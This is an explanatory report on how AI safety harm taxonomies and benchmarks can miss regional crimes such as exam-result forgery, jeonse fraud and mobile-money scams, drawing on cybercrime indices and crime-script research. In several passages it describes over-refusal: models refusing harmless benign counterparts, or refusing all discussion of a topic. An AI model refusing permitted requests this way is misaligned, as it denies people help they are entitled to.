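# Harm taxonomies for AI safety and regional crime patterns

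## What is a harm taxonomy, and how can it miss a threat?

A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of defined harm categories that people use to train, filter or test AI systems. Chatbot developers need one because "harmful" alone is too vague an instruction for a model or for the people who grade its answers. The taxonomy replaces that word with categories such as fraud, hate or weapons, which determine which requests a model learns to refuse and which ones testers try on it. Several of the best-known taxonomies grew out of the policies of large AI companies and of governments in the United States, Europe and China. But many crimes depend on institutions that exist in only one part of the world, and the writers of a general taxonomy may never have heard of those crimes.

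One example is a request to raise the grades on a result slip from the West African Senior School Certificate Examination. The West African Examinations Council holds this examination every year for secondary-school students in English-speaking West Africa, where its certificates are key qualifications, according to ICIR's *WAEC withholds 167,486 results over exam malpractice*, a Nigerian news report. Under section 8 of Nigeria's *Examination Malpractices Act* (1999), an adult who forges or fraudulently alters the scores on a slip or certificate faces four years in prison, or five if they teach or work for the examining body. Mensah (2025), in *WAEC releases 2025 provisional WASSCE results*, reported that the Council had warned Ghanaians against fraudsters who promise to "upgrade" results for a fee.

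AILuminate, an industry safety test, has an entry for nonviolent crimes that is broad enough to cover a forged examination slip. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists examples under that entry ranging from money laundering to arson, but none about examinations. Its guidance also leans towards marking truly ambiguous content as benign. A grader in Ohio could easily mistake an offer to upgrade somebody's examination result for a tutoring advertisement.

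### The basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is the injury or loss itself. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. Ghosh and colleagues follow the OECD in using the terms this way. They say they developed their taxonomy to sort hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm. A harm category is a single entry in such a taxonomy.

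A model refuses when it declines to help. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and testers look for it with benign counterparts, which are harmless requests on the same subjects as harmful ones. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) pairs a request for a fake charity's business model with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model that refuses both has probably learned to react to the subject rather than the intent.

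A guard model is a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, often by harm category. Red teaming means trying to provoke harmful answers to find weaknesses. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes existing red-teaming efforts as largely centralised and English-centric. A benchmark is more rigid than red teaming because it has a fixed set of test items and a fixed scoring method, which let people compare models.

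The usual score is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers with harmful help:

unsafe-response rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful test requests

Papers often call the share of harmful answers the attack success rate, though *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026), a study of Nigerian financial technology, calls it the "harmful output rate". A person or a model must decide which answers count as harmful, and the rules differ. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, a test of three models on Nigerian scenarios, count an answer as unsafe if it gives partial information that a reader could complete. The judging instructions in JailbreakBench require specific details before an answer counts. The choice of judge can matter more than the rules. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges on 300 items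 labeled by human experts. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, missed 61% of the harmful answers, while the best judge missed under 6%. Rates from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same judge.

### One category from policy to score

Fraud is a good example because its name and what it covers change at almost every stage. It starts in a usage policy, where a company tells customers what they may not do with its model. Companies often rewrite these policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a line-by-line study of them, found that OpenAI's 2024 version described some fraud-related risks in less detail than its 2023 version. The study also found that only DeepSeek and Baidu had language that fitted its narrower heading "fraudulent schemes". This doesn't mean the other companies permitted fraud; OpenAI, for example, addressed it in other terms.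 But anyone who builds a list from a policy adopts the wording one company used in one year.

To make training examples, developers next collect or generate requests under each heading, pair them with refusals or safe answers, and adjust the model until it responds in the same way to similar requests. The big companies seldom publish this material, but *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety data set for African languages, gives some idea of how people produce such requests. It used the language model Grok 3 to write two harmful and two harmless requests from the same local scenario, so that the setting stayed constant while the intent varied. If nobody supplies a scenario about examination results, the model has to generalise from other frauds in its training data.

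Many systems also have a guard model. The Llama Guard instructions that Chao and colleagues reprint list seven categories, none of which is fraud. A swindle belongs under "criminal planning", which forbids help with theft, kidnapping, financial crimes and similar activities, but allows explanations of how criminals work if the answer could not serve as a roadmap. The guard model receives these instructions with the conversation and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. Forging a school certificate is more a crime against an examining body than a financial crime in the usual sense, so the guard model must infer that the category applies.

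Test sets have their own categories. JailbreakBench contains ten requests under "fraud/deception". AILuminate has no separate fraud category and includes fraud under nonviolent crimes, along with drug, property, weapons, cyber and personal crimes. It has two sets of English prompts, a practice set and a secret official set, each with 1,000 prompts in this category. If the three suppliers who wrote the prompts had divided them evenly among the six kinds of crime, each set would have about 170 prompts for financial crime of every kind, including fraud.

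The last step is the published score. MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind AILuminate, has a panel of guard models and general language models judge the answers, then converts the result into one of five grades. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines "Good" as between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as a reference system, which MLCommons derives from the safest small, openly available models. "Excellent" means fewer than 0.1% violating answers. Suppose ten of the 12,000 official English prompts concerned forged examination results, and a model gave violating answers to those ten and no others. By simple division, its overall rate would be 0.083%, which would earn an "Excellent". Its separate grade for nonviolent crimes would be based on a rate of 1%, but the developer could not find out which crimes had caused it, because MLCommons releases no log of failed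 official items. A model that refused every prompt could also score well, since the benchmark does not measure usefulness.

### Three general lists compared

| | JailbreakBench | AILuminate | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Chao and colleagues, from three universities and Sony AI | Ghosh and colleagues, in an MLCommons working group | Researchers from ten universities and companies |
| Main sources | OpenAI's usage policies | Consensus of the working group | 8 government and 16 company documents |
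| Structure | 10 categories on one level | 12 categories in 3 groups | 4 levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories |
| Test items | 100 harmful, 100 benign | 24,000 per language | None in the list itself |

JailbreakBench is a tool for comparing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Chao and colleagues kept it small so that tests would run fast. Its ten categories are harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice, and government decision-making. Each has a one-line description, and some are close to circular, such as the one for economic harm, "activity that has high risk of economic harm". A fraud could plausibly fit under either economic harm or fraud and deception.

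Just over half of JailbreakBench's harmful requests are original. Another 27% come from HarmBench and the competition data that HarmBench incorporated, and HarmBench took its categories partly from four corporate use policies. Lists that look independent can thus draw on the same few sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, has since added 343 requests on topics JailbreakBench leaves out, such as local governance and regional conflicts.

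AILuminate's definitions are much fuller. Its physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Its nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. Sexual content and specialised advice form a "contextual" group, which an organisation may leave out if it is irrelevant to the product. Each entry separates acceptable from unacceptable answers. For most crimes, a model may describe the act but not enable, encourage or endorse it.

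Anyone could join the working group that wrote these definitions, though most members were researchers and engineers. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit, supported the work. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that version 1.0 treats all locales the same. They meant it as a common minimum for every region and left local requirements for later. The taxonomy has changed little since. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons' current overview, still lists twelve categories, though the safety tests now exist in English, French and Chinese. It also lists dozens of member organisations, but only one, a university in Oujda, Morocco, is identifiable as African. The new regional work has so far gone into a separate data set, Pluralis, which covers six Asia-Pacific countries.

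AIR 2024 is a single list of AI risks meant to cover several legal systems. Its researchers read government and company documents line by line, without help from language models, and made each specific risk they found an entry on the lowest level of the list. They then grouped these entries into broader categories. The government documents were two European laws, the October 2023 US executive order on AI, and five Chinese rules. The company documents came from nine developers.

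The total of 314 overstates how many separate threats the list contains. For privacy, the researchers combined each kind of violation with each kind of sensitive data, which gave 72 entries. For discrimination, they combined activities with protected characteristics, which gave another 60. These combinations make up 42% of the list.

AIR 2024 includes regional concerns, but only from places whose documents the researchers had collected. "Subverting state authority" comes mainly from Chinese rules and company policies, while "discouraging voting" is closer to European and American ones. The researchers collected no rules from African, South Asian or Latin American governments. They also left out company policies they found too general, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba.

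AIR 2024 is now two and a half years old and out of date. President Trump revoked its one American source in January 2025, and companies have changed their policies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the list into a test and found that 21 of the 45 third-level categories appeared in at most one of three earlier benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credited AIR 2024 for clear sources but faulted it for not specifying what risks might arise outside institutional frameworks. The list is compiled from what regulators and company lawyers have written down, so it cannot include a scam that none of them has described.

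No single list has taken its place. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) has 25 categories of harmful content alongside a catalogue of technical attacks. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues other people's frameworks, had grown to over 1,700 coded risks by December 2025 (*Repository Update*, 2025). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74 frameworks. The same survey describes a taxonomy based on the AIAAIC repository, which holds more than 2,200 incidents from media coverage. This taxonomy sorts harms into 9 categories and 69 sub-categories. A taxonomy built from incidents can include threats that no policy names, but only if journalists have noticed them. Taxonomies for particular regions have also begun to appear, including AfriGuard's, which has ten categories.

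### Three kinds of gap

A taxonomy has a *missing category* when none of its entries covers a threat. Said and Sani include electoral interference and social-media manipulation on West African platforms among their test scenarios. JailbreakBench has a disinformation heading for these, but AILuminate has no equivalent. Its defamation entry concerns false statements about living people, and its elections entry concerns advice without a disclaimer. A network of fake accounts that spreads a rumour about nobody in particular fits neither entry, so a grader could fail an answer that helps with it only if they knew that the conduct is a crime where the user lives.

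Filling such a gap requires a new entry, with a definition and a line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Adding a thirteenth category to AILuminate would be a lot of work, requiring about a thousand new official prompts in each language and evaluators that can recognise violations of it. New grades would also no longer be comparable with old ones, because MLCommons calibrates its scores to the whole set of hazards. Gaps of this kind are probably rarer than they look, though, because an entry as broad as "nonviolent crimes" can cover almost any offence.

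A taxonomy has *missing examples* when a category covers a threat in principle, but its training or test items contain no local form of it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria, prints a "criminal activity" test item, written in Hausa, about how to steal candles from Bath and Body Works, an American retail chain. A model that refuses has understood a Hausa sentence about theft, but the refusal is no evidence that the model would recognise meter tampering or "Yahoo-Yahoo", the Nigerian name for online fraud. Said and Sani included both in their own test. One printed item cannot show how common such translations are in the Hausa data, but it illustrates the difference between a translated prompt and a localised one, which a writer has rebuilt around local names, institutions or practices.

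The forged result slip belongs here too, at least for AILuminate's published definitions and examples. Adding a category called "examination fraud" would change little by itself, because a model learns nothing from a heading without items under it. Localised prompts would help, and developers can add them to the next version of a training or test set without changing the definitions. These prompts need benign counterparts, such as a student asking how to check a result through the Council's official system. If developers add only the harmful prompts, the model may refuse to discuss the examination at all.

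A *misplaced boundary* is a gap in which a taxonomy includes the category but draws the line between harmful and acceptable in the wrong place for the region. Parrish and colleagues point out that packing an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in most countries, but bringing one into Singapore is illegal. General lists also disagree with each other about tobacco. The Llama Guard instructions forbid encouraging people to use it, whereas AILuminate's entry on self-harm gives smoking as an example of something a model may encourage, and neither rule depends on where the user is.

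The line between harmful and acceptable content can also be too strict for a particular region. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* studies models that misclassify legitimate Nigerian financial messages as fraud, and tests whether instructions that name real Nigerian institutions reduce the error.

Adding examples won't correct a misplaced boundary if annotators label them by the existing definition, because each one reinforces the wrong boundary. Fixing the boundary means changing the definition, usually by making it depend on location, and that requires knowledge of local law and custom that a central team may lack. It also requires letting the same answer pass in one country and fail in another, which AILuminate's uniform treatment of locales rules out. Simple safe-or-unsafe labels make the problem harder to see. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026)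 argues that they obscure how far people disagree about where the boundary should be.

All three gaps can look the same from the outside, because in each case a model may give harmful help when it should have refused. To tell them apart, an investigator can first check the written definitions. If no entry fits the request, the category is missing. If an entry fits but wrongly allows the request, its boundary is in the wrong place. If an entry fits and its boundary is right, the investigator can then search the training and test items for similar requests.

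Outsiders often cannot take that last step. JailbreakBench is fully open, but the public can download only a tenth of AILuminate's practice prompts. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and its evaluators' training data secret for a good reason, to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. But this means a Nigerian researcher cannot check whether any of the 1,000 official prompts on nonviolent crimes are about a West African fraud.

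## How much does crime differ from one region to another?

A general list of harms can miss regional threats only if crime takes different forms in different places. Online crime may not vary this way, because a fraudster can reach a victim on another continent as easily as one next door. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to find out where cybercriminals live.

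### The World Cybercrime Index

Online offenders hide their location, and the technical traces they leave can mislead. Bruce and colleagues quote the example of an offender in Romania who controls infected computers in the United States, which send out spam linking to fake websites in China. Traffic logs would point to the United States and China but not to Romania. Court records identify offenders, but only those the police caught, and countries differ in how hard they try to catch them.

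The researchers therefore surveyed cybercrime investigators. They contacted 245 people, and 92 completed the survey between March and October 2021. Each had spent at least five years tracking cybercriminals and had a strong reputation among their peers. The researchers found most of them through personal contacts and referrals, and excluded academics and writers who do not pursue offenders themselves.

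The survey covered five types of profit-driven cybercrime: technical products and services, such as writing malware; attacks and extortion, such as ransomware; data and identity theft; scams; and cashing out or money laundering. For each type, an expert could name up to five countries where they thought the most significant offenders were based. They then rated each country's offenders from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. The score for one type of crime is:

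type score = average rating × (experts who named the country ÷ 92) × 10

A country would score 100 if every expert named it and rated it 10 on everything. The published overall scores equal the unweighted average of the five type scores.

| Country (overall rank) | Overall | Technical services | Attacks, extortion | Data theft | Scams | Cashing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (1) | 58.4 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 65.2 | 21.7 | 41.6 |
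| Ukraine (2) | 36.4 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 31.3 |
| China (3) | 27.9 | 40.2 | 24.2 | 34.9 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| United States (4) | 25.0 | 27.6 | 17.7 | 30.4 | 22.7 | 26.6 |
| Nigeria (5) | 21.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 14.9 |
| Romania (6) | 14.8 | 17.8 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| United Kingdom (8) | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 21.6 |
| Ghana (13) | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

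Nigeria's score for scams is more than twice that of any other country, while Russia and Ukraine lead on malware and extortion. The United Kingdom scores highest for laundering the proceeds. Experts named 97 countries at least once, but six of them (China, Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Romania and Nigeria) appear in the top ten for every type of crime.

Bruce and colleagues also calculated a "T-score" to show which countries specialise in technical crime. They multiplied a country's five scores by weights running from 2 for technical services down to −2 for cashing out, then summed the results. Romania and the United States score near zero because their offenders commit a mix of crimes. But a larger criminal industry also pushes a country's T-score further from zero. Scams make up 58% of Ghana's total points and 49% of Nigeria's, so Ghana is more specialised, but its T-score is only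 about −12, compared with about −58 for Nigeria.

Ghana's low ranking may also be misleading. If experts rated each country's scammers about as highly as its offenders in general, roughly 70 of the 92 named Nigeria for scams and about 13 named Ghana. Those who named Ghana gave its offenders slightly higher ratings, on average, than Nigeria's received. Ghana's score is low mainly because few experts thought to include it among the five countries they could name.

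A survey of expert opinion can show where experienced investigators believe the most serious offenders are, which is useful when no better data exist. It cannot count offences, and it will probably miss crimes that never reach these investigators. Of the 92 participants, 66 came from Europe and North America, eight from Africa and three from South America, and the survey was only in English. Participants gave somewhat higher ratings to their own countries, although the effect was inconsistent. Some were unsure whether "cashing out" referred to the country where people organise the scheme or the one where they collect the money. The rankings match earlier case studies of cybercrime, but there are few of these and they cover well-known hubs.

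*Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* maps the internet addresses involved in cybercrime and finds most of them in high-income regions, with few in Africa outside South Africa. The expert survey, by contrast, ranks Nigeria fifth. The two studies don't really conflict, since the map locates computers and the survey locates people.

The survey is five years old and seems to have had no second edition. Federico Varese, a co-author, said in the University of Oxford's *World-first Cybercrime Index maps the global geography of cybercrime* that the team hoped to test whether education, internet access, income or corruption explain the pattern. He took the results to support the view that cybercrime is "embedded within particular contexts".

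That conclusion is reasonable, but it is less useful for writing a harm taxonomy than it seems. The index shows that countries differ in their mix of crimes, but it has no data on whether a Ghanaian scam works differently from a Romanian one. Its single "scams" category covers advance-fee fraud, business email compromise (impersonating an executive or supplier by email to divert a payment) and fake auctions. A taxonomy with one entry for malware and another for fraud would already cover every column of the table.

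### Current patterns in Africa and Southeast Asia

The *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, combines data from security companies with a survey about 2025, which 36 of 49 African member countries answered. It sorts the continent into four groups. Southern Africa is highly connected and suffers the most damaging attacks, while West Africa reports fraud and scams most often. In East Africa, crime centres on mobile money, which people keep in accounts with a telephone company and use from their phones. Central Africa probably underreports, but has growing problems with networks of infected devices and with scams that manipulate employees.

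The differences between regions are less clear than these groups suggest. Of the countries that replied, 97% reported mobile-money fraud, which is supposed to be an East African speciality. INTERPOL, citing Microsoft, names West Africa as the most active region for business email compromise, but it also gives data from another company, TrendAI, in which 70% of detections originated in South Africa. South Africa also accounts for 92% of TrendAI's ransomware detections. A security company mostly detects attacks on its own customers' machines, so that figure may partly reflect where TrendAI sells its products.

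Regional differences also change from year to year. INTERPOL (2025) reported that cybercrime made up more than 30% of all reported crime in Western and Eastern Africa, but the 2026 edition puts Western and Southern Africa above 30%. That may be a real change, or it may reflect the survey response, since only 56% of East African members answered the later survey. Loss figures are no more certain. INTERPOL gives $484 million in reported losses for 2025 but estimates at least $5 billion in direct damage.

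The dominant problem in Southeast Asia is the scam compound, a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. A July 2026 assessment by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), an AFP story. UNODC (2024) estimated 2023 losses at $18–37 billion, but only for East and Southeast Asia, so part of the increase comes from counting more countries.

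Cambodia and Myanmar, which AFP describes as the main hubs, are missing from the top 15 of the World Cybercrime Index. The experts surveyed for the index named the countries where offenders are based, whatever their nationality, so the compounds should have counted. Either the industry was much smaller in 2021 or the experts had not yet noticed it. In either case, the five-year-old ranking is a poor basis for a regional taxonomy.

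### How an institution shapes an offence

Some offences depend on a particular local institution. In South Korea, many tenants pay no monthly rent and instead give the landlord a large lump sum, called *jeonse*, which the landlord must return when the lease ends. This is in effect a loan to the landlord, often of most of the tenant's savings. A dishonest landlord can hide heavy debts on the building or take the money with no intention of repaying it. If the building is then sold to pay creditors, those with earlier claims are paid first, and the tenant may get little or nothing.

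People everywhere conceal debts, but jeonse creates an opportunity for fraud because a private landlord holds a tenant's savings for years, and the tenant's protection depends on the order of claims in a property register. An American landlord can steal a deposit too, but it is usually a month or two's rent. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a safety test covering ten countries, uses jeonse fraud as its example of a harm that nobody could discover by translating generic English prompts.

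Their taxonomy has 25 subcategories that all ten countries share and another 25 for each country, based on its own institutions, platforms and laws. The researchers decided in advance to include five country-specific entries under each of five headings, so the even split is not evidence that half of all harm is local. They also added local details, such as the names of banks and messaging apps, to the shared entries, which suggests that many harms differ between countries only in such details.

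Mobile-money fraud is only partly specific to certain regions. Where people use a phone number to access their savings, the phone company does part of a bank's job, and the clerk who checks identity documents before issuing a SIM card helps protect customers' money. In a SIM swap, a fraudster gets the company to move the victim's number to a new card. SIM swaps can help thieves get into bank accounts in rich countries, while in Kenya they lead directly to the victim's mobile-money wallet.

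INTERPOL blames inconsistent identity checks, especially where telephone companies cannot verify customers in real time. It cites more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in Kenya in 2025 and an estimated $3.8 million taken from mobile wallets. That is about $31 a card, so perhaps most of the cards yielded no money, or many losses went unreported. Tanzania reported 19% fewer mobile fraud attempts after enforcing SIM registration more strictly. One before-and-after figure is weak evidence, but the fall is consistent with weak identity checks having created opportunities for fraud.

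Some local offences resemble legitimate business. In Côte d'Ivoire, the operators of unlicensed lending apps collected borrowers' personal data, then harassed them with automated calls and threats of public exposure. The authorities shut down two such platforms after finding abusive interest rates and extortion. A request to draft a firm reminder to a late borrower is ordinary office work almost anywhere, but someone who knew about these apps might examine the request more closely if it mentioned the borrower's family or employer.

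### Three meanings of "regional"

A crime can be regional because of where the offenders work, where the victims live or whose institutions the offenders exploit. Jeonse fraud is normally Korean in all three ways, since a landlord in South Korea cheats a tenant there through a Korean form of lease. Calling it "Korean fraud" therefore causes no confusion.

For the scam compounds, these meanings can give different regions. The sites are concentrated in Cambodia and Myanmar, but UNODC has identified workers from at least 80 countries and territories in compounds across the Mekong region. Within the area that UNODC studied, China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses. The syndicates first targeted mostly Chinese speakers but later targeted people worldwide, and they have advertised for staff who speak Polish and other European languages. If a recruit in Cambodia persuades a pensioner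 in Kraków to move money from a Polish bank into a fake investment, the offender is in Cambodia, but the victim and the bank are in Poland.

News agencies mix these meanings up. AFP presents UNODC's estimate of up to $114.1 billion as losses by victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026), presents the same sum as losses caused by groups based in Southeast Asia. These quantities differ because a victim in Sydney might have lost money to a fraudster in Lagos, and fraudsters in a Myanmar compound might have stolen from somebody in Ohio. The United States Institute of Peace did count by offender in 2024, and estimated worldwide thefts by Southeast Asian syndicates at $64 billion.

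For an AI system, the exploited institution is usually the most important of the three, because the text of a request often gives little indication of where its author is. Recognising the Kraków fraud requires some knowledge of Polish banks and how they contact their customers, and knowing about Cambodia would hardly help. The World Cybercrime Index maps offenders, so it measures the wrong thing for this purpose. If developers switched on regional rules according to the user's country, a Polish entry would apply only in Poland and would miss the recruit in Cambodia.

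The other two meanings still matter because the offender's location affects the language and slang of a request, and the victim's location often determines which laws apply and who can complain.

### The case against regional difference

Many people who study organised fraud would say that this emphasis on place is out of date. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026), a policy paper from an American think tank, describes scam operations as part of a market "unconstrained by geography or traditional jurisdictions". A lot of evidence supports this view.

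Criminal groups move when police put pressure on them. After raids on the big scam compounds, operators went abroad or reopened on a smaller scale in villas. "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped," a UNODC analyst said in Fortune's report. UNODC (2025) had already described Asian-led scam centres in Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and some Pacific islands. Africanews (2025) reported that Nigeria had become a hot spot. In raids in late 2024 and early 2025, police there arrested people from East and Southeast Asia on suspicion of cryptocurrency and romance scams. A taxonomy that listed those scams under "Southeast Asia" would have been wrong within a few years.

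Fraud methods can spread to new regions even when the criminal groups don't move. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, describes syndicates that increasingly act as service providers, selling fraud tools to others. A UNODC official quoted in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) compared this model to "corporate franchising". Workers who leave the scam compounds also take their skills home, as UNODC has seen in Africa and the Balkans. AI also makes this spread easier, because scammers can now approach victims in many languages at once. INTERPOL (2026) attributes 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa to AI-enabled methods.

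UNODC has changed its approach accordingly. Its 2019 assessment of Southeast Asia covered criminal markets one at a time. FCCT's *A new perspective on the criminal ecosystem in Southeast Asia* (2026), the invitation to the launch of the 2026 edition, describes those markets as having converged into a single, globally connected ecosystem.

For a taxonomist, the most worrying part of this argument is that most frauds share a structure: a false story, a reason to trust the person who tells it and a payment that the victim cannot easily reverse. Romance scams in Africa, as INTERPOL describes them, start on Facebook, move to WhatsApp and end in a demand for money, much like romance scams elsewhere. The jeonse request that Choi and colleagues print as an example says outright that its author plans to steal tenants' money, so a model could refuse it without any information about jeonse. If most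 harmful requests are this explicit, one good definition of fraud may replace many local ones.

I̶t is a strong case, but it proves less about institutions than about gangs.

A syndicate can move from Myanmar to Lagos in months, but it has to learn how local systems such as South Korea's lease system or Kenya's mobile wallets work before it can exploit them. Recruiters still advertise for staff who speak particular languages despite the availability of AI translation tools, presumably because those skills are still profitable. UNODC's regional representative said that returning workers were using existing criminal networks in their home countries. The Stimson Center attributes the rapid growth of scam operations partly to weak governance and limited policing in the places where the centres cluster.

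The choice of subject also affects the results. UNODC's assessment covers *transnational* organised crime, so it excludes a Korean landlord who cheats Korean tenants. The World Cybercrime Index has the opposite slant because experts were asked to name countries, so the result was bound to be a list of countries. Neither design could show how much of all fraud is local.

### When regional difference matters to a taxonomy

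A harm taxonomy needs to vary by region only if offences differ in form, not just in frequency. If Nigeria has more scams and Russia has more ransomware, the same list can cover both countries, though testers might reasonably want more fraud prompts for a product sold in Nigeria.

The difference also has to affect how a model or a grader interprets a request. Local knowledge adds little when the user says they intend to steal, but much more when the request sounds innocent to an outsider, as with the debt reminder in Côte d'Ivoire or the offer to "upgrade" an examination result. Nobody knows what share of real harmful requests sound innocent in this way, and the crime statistics cannot be used to estimate it because they record offences and losses, not what offenders typed into a chatbot.

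Then the model has to fail without the extra help. A large model was probably trained on a good deal of Korean news about jeonse fraud and may recognise it without a taxonomy entry. Or it may fail to connect that news to a request that never uses the word "fraud". Only tests can show which happens more often. The model's answer also has to be of some use to the offender, and someone who can already buy a complete fraud kit may gain little from a chatbot's advice.

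Finally, the difference has to last long enough to be worth recording. INTERPOL's regional rankings changed within a year, and the compounds can relocate before a standards committee can update an entry. Leases, examination boards and payment systems change more slowly, so an entry about the institution that offenders exploit should stay useful longer than one about where the offenders live.

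## What does crime script analysis add to a list of harms?

Harm taxonomies name offences but seldom describe how people commit them. "Fraud" covers both a Korean landlord who hides debts from a tenant and a caller who pretends to be a prosecutor, though the two exploit different institutions and would want different help from a chatbot. Criminologists describe such differences with crime scripts, which are step-by-step accounts of how offenders carry out a type of crime, including the people, tools, places and preconditions they need.

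### From restaurants to robberies

The idea of a script comes from research on how people understand stories. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who worked on simulating this ability on a computer, proposed that people store routine events as "scripts". In their best-known example, a restaurant customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Someone who knows this script and hears that a man finished his soup and ran out of the door can guess that he didn't pay.

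*The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (Cornish, 1994) applied the idea of a script to crime. Derek Cornish worked on situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than change the offender's character. That requires detailed knowledge of how a crime happens, and Cornish thought most accounts were patchy. For example, police who deal with stolen cars may study how thieves disguise them, because that helps to identify the cars, but neglect information that could prevent the theft.

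A crime script consists of scenes, which are stretches of action that each have a goal, roles, props (such as a car or a forged document) and a location. Cornish's template has nine scenes, which a burglary can illustrate. The burglar prepares, enters the neighbourhood (entry), waits near a house (precondition), checks whether anyone is home (instrumental precondition), approaches (instrumental initiation), breaks in (instrumental actualisation), collects the goods (doing), leaves the house (postcondition) and then leaves the area (exit).

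The choice of nine stages has no deep significance. Borrion, Ekblom and colleagues (2026), in *From storytelling to scripting*, traced it to a psychology experiment that needed ten scripts of equal length, for activities such as pitching a tent and riding a roller coaster. An earlier seven-stage model was too short for the experimenters, so they split one stage into three. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, considered the psychological foundations of crime scripts unclear and too narrow for current research. But Cornish offered the script as a metaphor, not as a theory of how offenders think, and a harm taxonomy needs only a useful description of what offenders do.

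Cornish also arranged scripts from general to specific. One example goes from theft of property to robbery, robbery from a person, and finally mugging on the subway, which Cornish called a "track". *Love as Bait*, a review of research on romance scams, similarly goes from fraud in general to dating fraud, online romance scams, and the version that suits a particular platform.

Harm taxonomies mostly stay near the top of this ladder, while most regional differences are near the bottom. JailbreakBench's "fraud/deception" is on the highest rung, and AILuminate's "nonviolent crimes" is broader still. Cornish warned that grouping crimes too early, often by "armchair speculation", hides differences that matter for prevention. He also insisted that the levels were a reminder to be specific, not a better way to classify crimes. A taxonomy with a category for every track would be unmanageable. Scripts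 are more useful within an existing category, as a guide to which training and test examples it needs.

Each scene is also a place to intervene. In invoice fraud inside a company, for example, an employee waits until colleagues leave, uses one of their computers, creates a false customer account and approves fictitious invoices. Automatic log-outs would make it harder to use a colleague's computer, and requiring two people to approve new accounts would make it harder to create a false one. An analyst who adds the company's own actions to the script, such as confirming each invoice, may also think of notifying the issuer's manager. But safeguards can also backfire. Cornish mentions posters that warned subway passengers about pickpockets. Passengers who read them checked their wallets, which showed watching thieves where the wallets were.

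### How researchers build a script

Researchers start with accounts of real cases, usually from interviews, police or court records, or public sources. In each account, they mark who did what, where and with which tools, then put the actions in order and group them into stages. When several cases follow the same route, researchers merge them into one script and note where offenders reach the same goal by different means.

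Borrion and colleagues recommend writing each step of a crime script as a change from one situation to another. In one step of an impersonation scam, a target who believes the caller is a prosecutor hears that criminals have used an account in the target's name, and begins to fear arrest. This makes gaps easier to spot, because each step has to begin where the previous one ended. If researchers know that a step happened but not how, they should mark the gap.

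Without shared rules, people can script the same crime very differently. Borrion and two colleagues found this in 2017 when they compared 21 scripts of the same CCTV footage. The scriptwriters had divided up the events by intuition, which made the scripts hard to compare.

*Goal driven crime scripting framework* (Dehghanniri, 2020) lists twelve quality criteria that Borrion proposed in 2013: accuracy, ambiguity, completeness, consistency, context, parsimony, precision, traceability, transparency, typology, uncertainty and usability. Some of them conflict. A complete script includes everything that affects whether the crime succeeds, while a parsimonious one omits whatever its users don't need. Traceability means that a reader can connect each detail to the script's purpose. One car-theft script includes the step "choose older Cortina" without explaining whether old Cortinas were easy to steal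 or just common, so a crime-prevention officer wouldn't know what to do about it. For a harm taxonomy, the equivalent test is whether a detail would change a label, a test item or a safeguard.

Checking a finished script is harder. Researchers can ask investigators to review it, have a second person code the same cases, or test it on cases they had set aside. None of these checks will reveal a method that the sources never recorded.

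Plenty of existing crime scripts cover fraud. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) reviewed more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018. Cybercrime was the most common subject, followed by corruption and fraud, and sexual offences were the least common.

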